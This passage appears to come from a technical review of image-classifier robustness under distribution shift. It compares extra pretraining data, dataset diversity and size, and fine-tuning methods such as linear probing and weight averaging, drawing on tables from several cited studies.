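Noisy Student is hard to classify as either extra data or a robustness algorithm, since it combines JFT images with a teacher's labels and strong distortions of the student's training images. The testbed has no EfficientNet-L2 trained on ImageNet alone and only one Noisy Student network, so that network's ρ of +1.11 can't be split between the data and the algorithm.

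Indirect evidence suggests that both the extra data and the training algorithm contributed to Noisy Student's ρ of +1.11. The ResNet-101 pretrained on JFT-300M with the dataset's own labels has a ρ of −0.23, so the images alone were not enough, at least for that smaller network. The large EfficientNets that use only augmentation have a ρ between +0.08 and +0.32, so augmentation alone was not enough either. Noisy Student's large ρ on the video consistency test also suggests a role for the algorithm. Adversarial training is the only other method with large gains on that test, and Taori and colleagues note that other researchers had recently found that self-training also helps against adversarial attacks. A student network trained to give the same answer for many distorted versions of an image would plausibly be more consistent from frame to frame.

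### What each approach cost

JFT-300M is about 230 times the size of ImageNet's training set, and the 940 million Instagram images are about 730 times its size. The usual summary, which rounds these multiples up to 300 to 1,000, is that the extra images added about one point of effective robustness (ρ). DeepAugment makes two distorted copies of each ImageNet image, which triples the training set without collecting new images. For ρ alone on a ResNet-50, it is by far the more data-efficient method.

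The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in image counts. The Instagram hashtag networks processed 1.9 billion images in pretraining, against about 100 million for an ordinary ImageNet schedule, so the compute ratio is closer to 20 than to the 730 for image counts. The extra images raised ImageNet accuracy as well as ρ. The ResNet-50 trained on Instagram images gained 5.1 points on ImageNet and 8.3 on ImageNetV2, while the DeepAugment network gained 0.5 and 2.1.

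Extra data and robustness algorithms can be combined, but the testbed has no network that uses both Instagram pretraining and DeepAugment, so it can't show whether their gains would add up.

### Later comparisons

Two later studies tested algorithms and pretraining together, on tasks other than ImageNet. Both report accuracy rather than effective robustness (ρ), so their gains include any improvement that comes simply from a network being better at the task.

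In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models with 26 methods. They created three kinds of shift and combined them. In the first, a feature such as background colour correlates with the label in training but not in testing. In the second, some values of a feature are rare in training, and in the third, some are missing from training. Most methods used a ResNet-18, trained both from scratch and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy on five datasets with controlled shifts and on three with naturally occurring ones (wildlife cameras, satellite images and tissue slides).

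| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no special method | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Simple augmentations (average of 4) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| De-biasing methods (average of 3) | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Methods for unseen domains (average of 4) | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
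| General out-of-distribution methods (average of 3) | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

Pretraining added 19 points to the plain network on the controlled datasets. The best algorithm without pretraining, a random augmentation scheme called RandAugment, added 9. On the natural datasets, no algorithm improved a network trained from scratch by more than half a point, whereas pretraining added almost 8. Augmentation lowered accuracy slightly without pretraining but added another 7 points to the pretrained network, so the two worked best together in these experiments.

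These results provide little evidence about JFT-300M or Instagram, because the pretraining data here is ImageNet. The controlled tasks also have only 49 to 1,600 training images, too few for a network to learn much from scratch, so much of the 19-point difference is probably ordinary accuracy rather than effective robustness.

Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the others, which seems to contradict the ImageNet results. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. A method that improves a network in general raises its accuracy under every shift, and only a measure like ρ would remove that common gain.

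Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks for domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and is tested on a kind left out of training. They compared their best network with published results for a ResNet-50 trained with the best of many specialised algorithms.

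| Dataset | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, best algorithm | Best pretrained network, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

The best algorithm added one or two points, while the better network added between 6 and 25. However, the winning networks were vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so architecture and size changed along with the data. Other results from the same study suggest that architecture and size matter a great deal. With the same fine-tuning settings and ImageNet as the only pretraining data, replacing a ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger convolutional network, added 10.7 points on PACS, 16.7 on OfficeHome, 12.5 on DomainNet and 4.0 on VLCS. Larger pretraining sets did help when Naganuma and colleagues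 kept the architecture fixed, but the gains of 6 to 25 points can't be attributed to the data alone.

The study also gives a reason to distrust training recipes tuned to ImageNet. Some newer recipes for the ResNet-50 raise its ImageNet accuracy by up to five points, but the resulting networks often did worse than the original ResNet-50 after fine-tuning on the new tasks. They followed the usual trend on ImageNet-A and similar test sets, so tests built around ImageNet's own classes would not have revealed the problem.

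## Does the gain come from more images or from more diverse ones?

Comparing the public networks can't settle this, because the datasets larger than ImageNet also differ from it in other ways, such as their categories and image sources. To separate quantity from diversity, researchers have to train networks on datasets in which one changes and the other stays fixed. Taori and colleagues trained eight such networks in 2020 and credit diversity for the gains. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) and credit quantity. Part of the disagreement comes from what each group means by "diversity" and "quantity".

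### What "diverse" and "more" can mean

Papers on this subject use "diversity" for at least three properties of a dataset:

- Class count: how many categories the labels distinguish.
- Variety within a class: how much the images with one label differ, for example whether "dog" covers one breed or twelve.
- Variety of sources: how many different places or kinds of image the collection draws on, such as Flickr uploads, stock photographs and drawings.

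A dataset can be diverse in one way but not in another. iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, has 5,089 classes, five times as many as ImageNet, but every class is a living thing. The Instagram images used to train the public networks match only about 1,500 hashtags, but they probably show each thing in many more settings than ImageNet does.

"More data" can mean more images like those in the task's own training set, or more images from an outside collection that the network sees before fine-tuning. Experiments with these two kinds of data give opposite results.

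### More images of the same kind

Taori and colleagues randomly cut ImageNet's training set by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, to between 640,000 and 40,000 images, and trained a ResNet-50 on each subset. Accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 fell with every cut, but effective robustness (ρ) did not change, so the networks only moved down the line that relates the two accuracies.

To test whether the number of classes mattered, Taori and colleagues trained the other three networks on 500, 250 and 125 of the ImageNet classes and compared them on the 125 classes they had in common. Accuracy again changed, but ρ did not.

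Miller and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale. They trained neural networks and older methods on random subsets of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. The subsets ranged from 1% to 80% of the training set. On CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of the test set, the models stayed on the line fitted to models trained on the full set, with an R² of 0.99. Subsampling also left the line unchanged on four other shifts, including satellite images and images with artificial fog.

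These experiments show that adding more images of the same kind does not produce effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet. Taori and colleagues point out that size might matter only above that, once accuracy on the original test set is nearly saturated. Their testbed gives some reason to doubt this, because the ResNet-18 student trained with Instagram images has the largest ρ of the eleven Instagram networks even though its ImageNet accuracy, about 73%, is among the lowest of the networks trained with extra data.

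### More images from outside

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues at Google ran the largest controlled experiment on outside data, described in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They pretrained an ordinary ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide, on subsets of ImageNet-21k and of JFT-300M. The subsets ranged from 1.28 million images, the size of ImageNet, to 13 million. For each size they trained for several lengths of time, from 112,000 steps to 1.12 million, with 1,024 images per step. They then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet with the Big Transfer recipe.

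The table gives their ImageNetV2 results for the ResNet-101x3 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Each number is the percentage by which the error rate fell compared with the smallest dataset and shortest run.

| Training steps | 1.28 million images | 5.2 million images | 13 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 0 | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| 457,000 | 1.9% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| 1,120,000 | −4.9% | 20.1% | 32.3% |

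Training ten times longer on the same 1.28 million images made the network slightly worse, probably because it overfitted. With ten times as many images and the same number of steps, the error fell by a quarter or more. The pattern was the same on the other natural test sets. For the largest dataset and longest run, the error fell by 32% on ImageNet-A and 25% on ObjectNet, but by only 17% on the YouTube frames.

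Network size also mattered. In the shortest runs, replacing the ResNet-50 with the ResNet-101x3 cut the ImageNetV2 error by 10% with 1.28 million images and by 21% with 13 million. Kolesnikov and colleagues had similarly found in Big Transfer that only large networks made full use of JFT-300M.

A lower error rate does not by itself show effective robustness (ρ), because the ImageNetV2 fit predicts that a standard model will cut its ImageNetV2 error by nearly a third when its ImageNet accuracy rises from 76% to 85%. Djolonga and colleagues do not include ImageNet accuracy in these grids, so ρ can't be calculated from them, but related networks suggest that it was small. The five Big Transfer networks in the 2020 testbed had the same kind of ImageNet-21k pretraining and the same fine-tuning, and all five have a negative ρ on ImageNetV2. Across the 39 models that Djolonga and colleagues compare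 in another part of the study, the rankings by ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy are almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy is 0.84, which leaves more room for a real gain on ObjectNet.

Djolonga and colleagues pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 plain backgrounds and varied each object's position, size and rotation. As the pretraining set grew, accuracy became more even across all three, and the improvement was greatest for small objects that cover 10% to 20% of the picture. Some of this may follow from higher overall accuracy, since accuracy can vary less when a network gets most images right. Still, the result is evidence that more images from one source can teach a network to ignore changes that are common in natural test sets.

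#### Fractions of JFT

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness (ρ) using ResNet-101x3 networks that Djolonga and colleagues had pretrained on random fractions of JFT-300M. They fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-10 and tested it after every epoch on CIFAR-10.1, a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set. They then recorded each network's highest ρ during fine-tuning.

This peak rose with the number of JFT images, was highest at 32 million, and then levelled off. Andreassen and colleagues suspect that the pretraining schedule caused the plateau, because every network trained for the same number of steps regardless of dataset size. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about what 300 million images could do with enough training.

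During fine-tuning, ρ rises and then falls as accuracy improves, so a network with a high peak may end up with no more effective robustness than one with a low peak. The peak measures how much robustness the pretrained features made available, and most of that was gone by the time the network reached its highest accuracy.

Because the fractions are random, the mix of images stays roughly constant, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of quantity. But larger samples are also more varied, because JFT is very uneven. More than 3,000 of its categories have fewer than 100 images each, and a random sample of one image in 300 would miss most of those categories entirely.

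Andreassen and colleagues also compared whole datasets. For the two larger Big Transfer architectures, pretraining on JFT gave the highest peak effective robustness and pretraining on ImageNet the lowest. For the smallest architecture, a ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet gave a higher peak than pretraining on ImageNet-21k or JFT. The researchers could not tell whether this comes from a property of small networks or from a detail of the pretraining that they had no access to.

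The order of the datasets mattered too. One set of networks was pretrained on ImageNet-21k alone, and another on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet, before both were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The extra stage lowered the peak by about one point even though it added training images, so image count can't explain the difference. The last dataset before fine-tuning apparently matters more than the total number of images.

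#### When JFT made a network worse

Scale did not help in one case of self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. In *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets*, Tomasev, Bica and colleagues (2022) introduced RELICv2, which trains a network to produce similar internal representations for differently cropped and altered copies of the same picture. They pretrained a ResNet-50 with RELICv2 and then trained a linear probe (a new last layer on frozen features) on ImageNet's labels.

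| Self-supervised method | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on JFT-300M (longest run) |
|---|---|---|
| RELICv2 | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| BYOL, an older method | 74.3% | 67.9% |

These are ImageNet accuracies. The longest JFT runs processed as many images as 5,000 passes through ImageNet, or about 20 passes through JFT, so lack of training is an unlikely explanation.

JFT pretraining almost certainly lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2 as well. The RELICv2 network pretrained on ImageNet gets 65.3% there, almost exactly what the baseline line predicts. The JFT version gets 71.4% on ImageNet, for which the line predicts 58.8% on ImageNetV2. To match the ImageNet version, it would need an effective robustness ρ of +6.5 points, three times the largest value on ImageNetV2 in the 2020 testbed. It may have gained some effective robustness, but hardly enough to make up for the accuracy it lost on ImageNet.

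JFT was probably at a disadvantage here. A ResNet-50 is small for a dataset of that size, and the network pretrained on ImageNet had already seen the images that Tomasev and colleagues used to train the linear probe.

### Changing the variety at a fixed size

Ramanujan and colleagues tested the three kinds of diversity one at a time, mainly on iWildCam, a task in which a network identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the wild. The fine-tuning set has about 130,000 images. One test set comes from the same cameras on other days, and the shifted one comes from cameras that are not in the fine-tuning set. The score is macro F1, which averages performance over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

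Ramanujan and colleagues chose iWildCam because pretraining clearly matters there. Miller and colleagues had found that networks pretrained on ImageNet lie on a higher line on iWildCam than networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2 and a set of satellite images, ImageNet pretraining only moved networks along the ordinary line, so there was no robustness gain to analyze. Ramanujan and colleagues used the two iWildCam lines as reference points and checked where a network landed after each change to its pretraining data. This measure is coarser than ρ on ImageNetV2, partly because the networks trained from scratch scatter widely around their line (R² = 0.54).

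| What changed in the pretraining data | What stayed fixed | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images, down to 5,000 | 1,000 classes | Fell steadily; 25,000 images still helped clearly, 5,000 not at all |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | The images | Slightly lower at 232, lower again at 17; even 5 classes beat no pretraining |
| 600 classes of objects or 400 classes of animals | About 600,000 images | None |
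| Four times as many classes, or four times as many images per class | 60,000 or 300,000 images in total | None |
| 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each of 16 broad classes | Number of images, labels | None |
| iNaturalist or ImageNet | 150,000 images, 1,000 classes | None |
| Computer-generated fractal patterns in place of photographs | 150,000 images | Much lower, but better than no pretraining |
| Realistic images from the generator Stable Diffusion | 150,000 or 1.2 million images | None at 150,000; slightly lower at 1.2 million |

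The comparison of objects and animals is the most surprising, because iWildCam's categories are all animals. Networks pretrained only on pictures of objects such as furniture and vehicles were as robust on new cameras as networks pretrained only on animals, though slightly less accurate. Animals in the background of the object pictures can't explain this, since only about 1% of a checked sample had both object and animal labels. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that once the images and labels are varied enough, making them more varied or more relevant adds almost nothing.

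The conclusion that quantity is the main factor needs some qualification, because all the pretraining runs lasted 90 passes through the data. A network pretrained on 25,000 images therefore took about a fiftieth as many training steps as one pretrained on all of ImageNet, so part of the apparent effect of dataset size may be an effect of training length.

Robustness improved as the number of pretraining images grew from 5,000 to about a million, roughly the size of ImageNet, but the next 300-fold increase brought no further gain. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on iWildCam. Two had been pretrained on 15 million images, from YFCC-100M and LAION, and others on 400 million collected by OpenAI. All of them had the same effective robustness as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. JFT-300M is within the range where robustness stayed flat, but the Instagram collection,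 with 940 million images, is larger than any set they tested.

A further test without fine-tuning gave a similar result. CLIP models trained on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION images all fell on the same line on ImageNetV2, and the same was true on ImageNet-Sketch. On Sketch, they were well above networks trained on ImageNet alone. Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that the differences in dataset size were still too small to show an effect.

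The effect of class count also depended on the shift. In DomainNet, a collection of the same objects in six styles, ImageNet pretraining gave a clear gain for only one pair of styles, with the network trained on infographics and tested on sketches. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 eliminated that gain, although the same change had barely mattered on iWildCam.

### Mixing sources

Of the kinds of diversity, variety of sources best distinguishes web collections from ImageNet. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Quality Not Quantity* by training CLIP models on six public sources and testing them, without fine-tuning, on ImageNet and four shifted test sets.

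| Source | Kind of image | Images | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr uploads | 15 million | – |
| LAION | Pictures from web pages | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | Pictures from web pages | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| Shutterstock | Stock images | 15 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Posts from 350 Reddit forums | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| WIT | Wikipedia illustrations | 5 million | – |

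No source was the most robust on every test set. On ImageNetV2, all six produced the same line, so the choice of source made no difference to effective robustness. The carefully curated Wikipedia images did not beat the loosely filtered web collections.

Nguyen and colleagues then combined sources. A model trained on 7.5 million YFCC images and 7.5 million LAION images fell between the lines for 15 million images from each source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million images produced nearly the same line as the mixture of 15 million, so doubling the data without changing its composition had almost no effect on robustness. They found the same pattern when they trained ordinary classifiers on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes, so it is not limited to training with captions.

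They describe this as dilution because a mixture is less robust to a given shift than the best single source, though it is more robust than the worst. If a model will be used on sketches, the source that does best on sketches is the better choice, but the mixture may be reasonable when the shift isn't known in advance.

Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave almost the same line as training one model on the mixture. A dataset builder can therefore estimate the effect of adding a source without training a new model on all the data. The result also suggests that a model trained on two sources combines what it would have learned from each, and that training on several sources does not in itself teach it to handle a new source.

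If that is right, the number of sources matters less than whether any of them contains images like those in the shifted test. An experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is consistent with this. Increasing the share of renditions in a training set of fixed size greatly improved accuracy on renditions but not on photographs.

### Why one group credits diversity and the other quantity

Taori and colleagues inferred the importance of diversity mostly by elimination. Neither more ImageNet images nor, for the ResNet-101, JFT's 300 million images raised ρ. Some networks trained with outside data did lie above the line, so something other than the number of images had to be responsible, and Taori and colleagues suggest the diversity or quality of the labels. They never varied the diversity of outside data directly, and the one kind of diversity they did vary, ImageNet's class count, had no effect.

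Ramanujan and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying the pretraining data and keeping the fine-tuning set fixed. However, their pretraining sets were mostly no larger than ImageNet, and their main distribution shift was between cameras rather than between ways of collecting photographs. The pretraining sets they compared were also all fairly diverse. Even the least diverse set in their within-class test had four ImageNet classes in each broad class, and they note that their result would not hold for a dataset made by repeating one image.

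Andreassen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results: dataset size matters only when the images come from a different distribution than the task's own training set. This is true of all the pretraining images in the iWildCam experiments and none of the images in the ImageNet subsets, so each group would be right about its own experiment. Extra images help if they contain something the task's training set lacks, and the first few hundred thousand help most.

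For collections larger than ImageNet, the controlled evidence suggests that composition matters more than size. Effective robustness stayed flat between 10 and 100 million LAION images, between 15 and 30 million mixed images, and between ImageNet's 1.28 million images and CLIP's 400 million. The only exception in this range is peak effective robustness (ρ) on CIFAR-10.1, which rose with the number of JFT images up to 32 million. Differences between sources were large on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

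The Instagram networks gain one to two points on ImageNetV2. Dataset composition does not yet explain this, because models trained on the six web sources all fell on the same line on that test. Instagram's images may have some property that the six sources lack, and part of the gain may also have come from the training method. The Instagram students gained about 0.7 points more ρ than the YFCC students. YFCC images did no worse than other web images in the CLIP models, which makes it slightly more likely that the stronger Instagram teacher caused that gap.

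### What experiment would decide

A decisive experiment would vary the size and the composition of the pretraining set independently. Researchers would build sets of, say, 1, 10, 100 and 500 million images, each size in three versions: photographs from one site, photographs from many sites, and photographs mixed with renditions. They would pretrain the same networks on each set with the same kind of labels, fine-tune them on ImageNet, and measure ρ on several test sets at the end of training.

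If the number of images causes the gain, ρ should rise with size in every version. If the variety of sources causes it, ρ should rise from one version to the next at equal size. If Ramanujan and colleagues are right that there is a threshold, ρ should rise with size at first and then level off, wherever the images come from. The outcome could also differ between test sets, with composition determining ρ on ImageNet-R and neither factor having much effect on ImageNetV2.

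The experiment needs to vary training length separately from dataset size, as the grids of Djolonga and colleagues do. With a fixed number of steps, the network may never see most of a large dataset, while with a fixed number of passes, the larger dataset gets more training. Their networks could already provide much of the half of the experiment that tests dataset size, because adding each network's ImageNet accuracy to the published grids would allow ρ to be computed from the error reductions.

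The experiment would also need many networks. Standard models above 76% on ImageNet scatter around the ImageNetV2 line by about 0.4 points, so the difference in ρ between two single networks has a typical error of nearly 0.6 points, about half the size of the gains being measured. Training four architectures for each combination of size, composition and training length would halve that error if their deviations were independent. With four sizes, three compositions and three training lengths, that makes 144 pretraining runs.

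## What does fine-tuning do to the gain?

A network pretrained on a large outside dataset lies much further above the baseline line before fine-tuning on ImageNet than afterward. Taori and colleagues did not see this because they tested only finished networks. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness (ρ) after every epoch, or pass through the fine-tuning set.

### Effective robustness epoch by epoch

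Andreassen and colleagues took Big Transfer networks of three sizes, all pretrained on JFT-300M, gave each a new last layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and trained it for 100 epochs. ρ on ImageNetV2 began near zero, rose as ImageNet accuracy improved, peaked and then fell. Larger networks had higher peaks. Networks that started from random weights stayed close to the baseline throughout.

Andreassen and colleagues say that ρ on ImageNetV2 vanishes by the end of fine-tuning, but they also report a value of about one point for the largest network when fully fine-tuned. The same network's ρ was still positive at the end on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The researchers don't know why these two sets differ from ImageNetV2. For ImageNet-R, the reason may be that JFT-300M contains renditions.

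These runs were linear probes, which train only a new last layer on frozen pretrained features, so damage to the features can't explain why ρ fell. More likely, the last layer gradually adapted to patterns that predict labels better on ImageNet than on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues also compared training only the last layer with training the whole network, using six smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. ρ followed nearly the same course either way, and changing the learning rate made little difference.

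### Testing JFT networks without fine-tuning

A zero-shot evaluation uses no ImageNet training. JFT-300M has a close match for most ImageNet classes, so Andreassen and colleagues kept the network's original JFT output layer and used a hand-made map between the two sets of classes. The network's prediction for an ImageNet image is the ImageNet class whose JFT counterpart scores highest.

Tested this way, a Big Transfer network had about the same ρ on ImageNetV2 as the best zero-shot CLIP model, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. It had learned only from category labels, so a ρ of that size does not require image-text training.

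Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, ran a similar test on ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer pretrained on JFT-300M. They found a JFT match for 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted every image from the other 27 as an error, both before and after fine-tuning. These errors affect both test sets equally, which inflates ρ, so it is safer to calculate ρ on the 973 classes alone. With the ImageNetV2 fit of Andreassen and colleagues, ρ is about +5.2 before fine-tuning and +0.7 after.

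### How much is there to lose?

The peak in ρ comes partly from how ρ is defined. By the same fit, a perfectly robust network, with equal accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, would have a ρ of 2.5 points at 10% accuracy, 13.0 at 65% and 9.8 at 85%. The maximum possible ρ therefore rises and then falls as accuracy improves. When Andreassen and colleagues expressed ρ as a share of this maximum, the peak disappeared and the share mostly declined during fine-tuning.

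They also point out that replacing some of a network's answers with guesses can give it a high ρ. Doing this to about 15% of the fine-tuned ViT-H/14's answers, chosen at random, lowers its ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, the same as before fine-tuning. The last column of the table gives the resulting accuracy on each test set, calculated from the results of Wortsman and colleagues.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, with 15% guesses |
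|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.9% | 85.4% | 72.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 66.1% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 57.0% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| ObjectNet | 59.2% | 63.1% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 58.4% | 60.8% | 51.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 85.9% | 84.9% | 72.5% |

On ImageNetV2, the network before fine-tuning does no better than the fine-tuned network with some of its answers replaced by guesses. Its high ρ there is therefore not good evidence that it is more robust to new photographs. Some of its errors may come from JFT categories that don't mean quite the same as their ImageNet counterparts. Such errors would lower accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 by the same proportion, as guessing does.

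On the other four sets, careless fine-tuning reduced the network's effective robustness by 3 to 13 points. Accuracy fell only on ImageNet-R, by one point. On the other three sets it rose, but by much less than on ImageNet.

The small gains in the 2020 testbed are therefore what remained after fine-tuning. A ρ near zero, such as that of the ResNet-101 pretrained on JFT-300M, does not show that the network learned nothing new from the outside images. Stopping fine-tuning when the gain peaks does not solve the problem, because the network is then less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 than at the end of fine-tuning.

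### Remedies that failed

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping ρ high at high accuracy on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted test set.

- Replaying old data: while a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet learned CIFAR-10, they kept feeding it ImageNet images, with 1, 10 or 100 ImageNet batches for every CIFAR-10 batch. Without replay, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. With replay, it ended at 63%, but ρ on CIFAR-10.1 was no higher.
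- Keeping the old classes: they mapped the ten CIFAR-10 classes to matching ImageNet classes so that a Big Transfer network could keep its pretrained last layer. This did not change ρ at the end of training, even with replay. A weak penalty for moving the layer's weights away from their starting values did not help, and a strong one kept the network from reaching high accuracy.
- Training on harder examples: the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher ρ than 5,000 random ones, but lower accuracy. Starting with the full training set and gradually dropping the easiest images had no effect on ρ.

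The replay result suggests that forgetting the pretraining task does not explain the loss of ρ, since the network retained most of what it had learned from ImageNet and still lost ρ. However, CIFAR-10.1 is a very mild shift, and none of these networks had been pretrained on JFT-300M. The same remedies might preserve more of ρ on a test set like ImageNet-R.

### Tasks where some of the gain survives

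Whether a gain survives fine-tuning also depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that the gain from ImageNet pretraining remains after fine-tuning on iWildCam but not on CIFAR-10.2 or satellite images. On iWildCam, the 66 pretrained networks fall along a higher line, which fits them with an R² of 0.88. The size of the gain still varies with the fine-tuning settings, especially weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

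Miller and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from viewpoint. ImageNet's photographs show things from many angles, which may help a network recognize animals photographed by an unfamiliar camera. This would help less with satellite images, which are always taken from above. Miller and colleagues did not test this idea, but it fits a later finding by Ramanujan and colleagues that pretraining on objects such as furniture helped on iWildCam as much as pretraining on animals.

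Miller and colleagues could also test ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning, because all CIFAR-10 classes have counterparts in ImageNet. These networks were nearly as accurate on CIFAR-10.2 as on CIFAR-10, which put them above the ordinary line. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 brought them back to the line. Part of the usual drop on CIFAR-10.2 therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10. The rest probably comes from the new images being harder for current networks, since even the networks without fine-tuning did slightly worse on them.

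ImageNet pretraining did not help on Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals. Accuracy on a new hospital remained about as unpredictable as before.

### Training a linear probe first

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed training a linear probe and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. They explained the benefit with a simple model that predicts vᵀBx from an input x. The matrix B turns x into a few features, and the vector v, the last layer, combines them into a prediction.

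In ordinary fine-tuning, the last layer v starts out random, and v and the feature extractor B change together. The updates to B are always combinations of the training inputs, so B changes only in directions that occur in the training data, and its response to any other direction stays the same. The last layer adapts to the changed features and then gives wrong answers for inputs whose features did not change.

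Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in all the training data. The pretrained feature is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. A linear probe learns to multiply this feature by a head weight of v = 2, which gives the correct answer on every input. Fine-tuning from v = 1 ends at about v = 1.2 with the feature 0.83x₁ + 0.5x₂, so the model predicts x₁ + 0.6x₂. This is correct on the training data but gives x₂ too little weight. Starting fine-tuning from the linear probe avoids this, because v = 2 already fits the training data and neither the head nor the feature needs to change.

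Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | Original test sets | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

They also tested the explanation directly by measuring how much the features changed on one animal-recognition task. Full fine-tuning changed them more for familiar images than for shifted ones, as the theory predicts, and the two-step method changed them about 20 times less. Stopping full fine-tuning early did not close the gap. Even when they chose the stopping point using the shifted test sets, it reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe.

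The linear probe's advantage over full fine-tuning depends on a large shift and good pretrained features. For a CLIP network fine-tuned on ImageNet, the linear probe was 18 points better than full fine-tuning on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but 1.8 points worse on ImageNetV2. Full fine-tuning also did better than the probe on a shifted animal task when the pretrained network was weaker.

Feature distortion is only part of the problem. Andreassen and colleagues kept the JFT features fixed, but ρ on ImageNetV2 still fell to about one point or less. For a large CLIP network tested by Wortsman and colleagues, ρ on ImageNetV2 similarly fell from about +5.8 before fine-tuning to +0.3 when only the last layer was trained and −0.1 with full fine-tuning. Most of the loss on ImageNetV2 seems to come with the new last layer, while distorted features matter more on larger shifts. Kumar and colleagues did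 not test any network pretrained on JFT-300M or Instagram, so it is unclear how much the two-step method would have helped the networks in the 2020 testbed.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune a network in the usual way and then average its weights with the ones it had before. If θ₀ is the set of weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the set after it, the new network has the weights

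θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than the original. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally gives one that performs no better than chance. It works here because both sets of weights come from the same training run, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between them.

The method improved all the large pretrained models in the table, including the one pretrained on JFT-300M. ALIGN is an image-text model like CLIP and BASIC-L. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, followed by average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

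| Network | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Equal average (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.6% / 73.3% | 86.2% / 68.6% | 86.8% / 76.9% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% / 74.6% | 88.2% / 75.0% | 86.3% / 78.4% |
| BASIC-L | 85.6% / 84.1% | 87.5% / 76.3% | 87.9% / 83.4% |
| ViT-H/14, JFT-300M | 72.9% / 65.3% | 85.4% / 69.8% | 82.9% / 72.1% |

For CLIP, the equal average of the two original networks is more accurate than either on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Its ρ on ImageNetV2 is about +1.8, while the fine-tuned network has a ρ of about zero and lower ImageNet accuracy. None of the remedies that Andreassen and colleagues tried achieved this.

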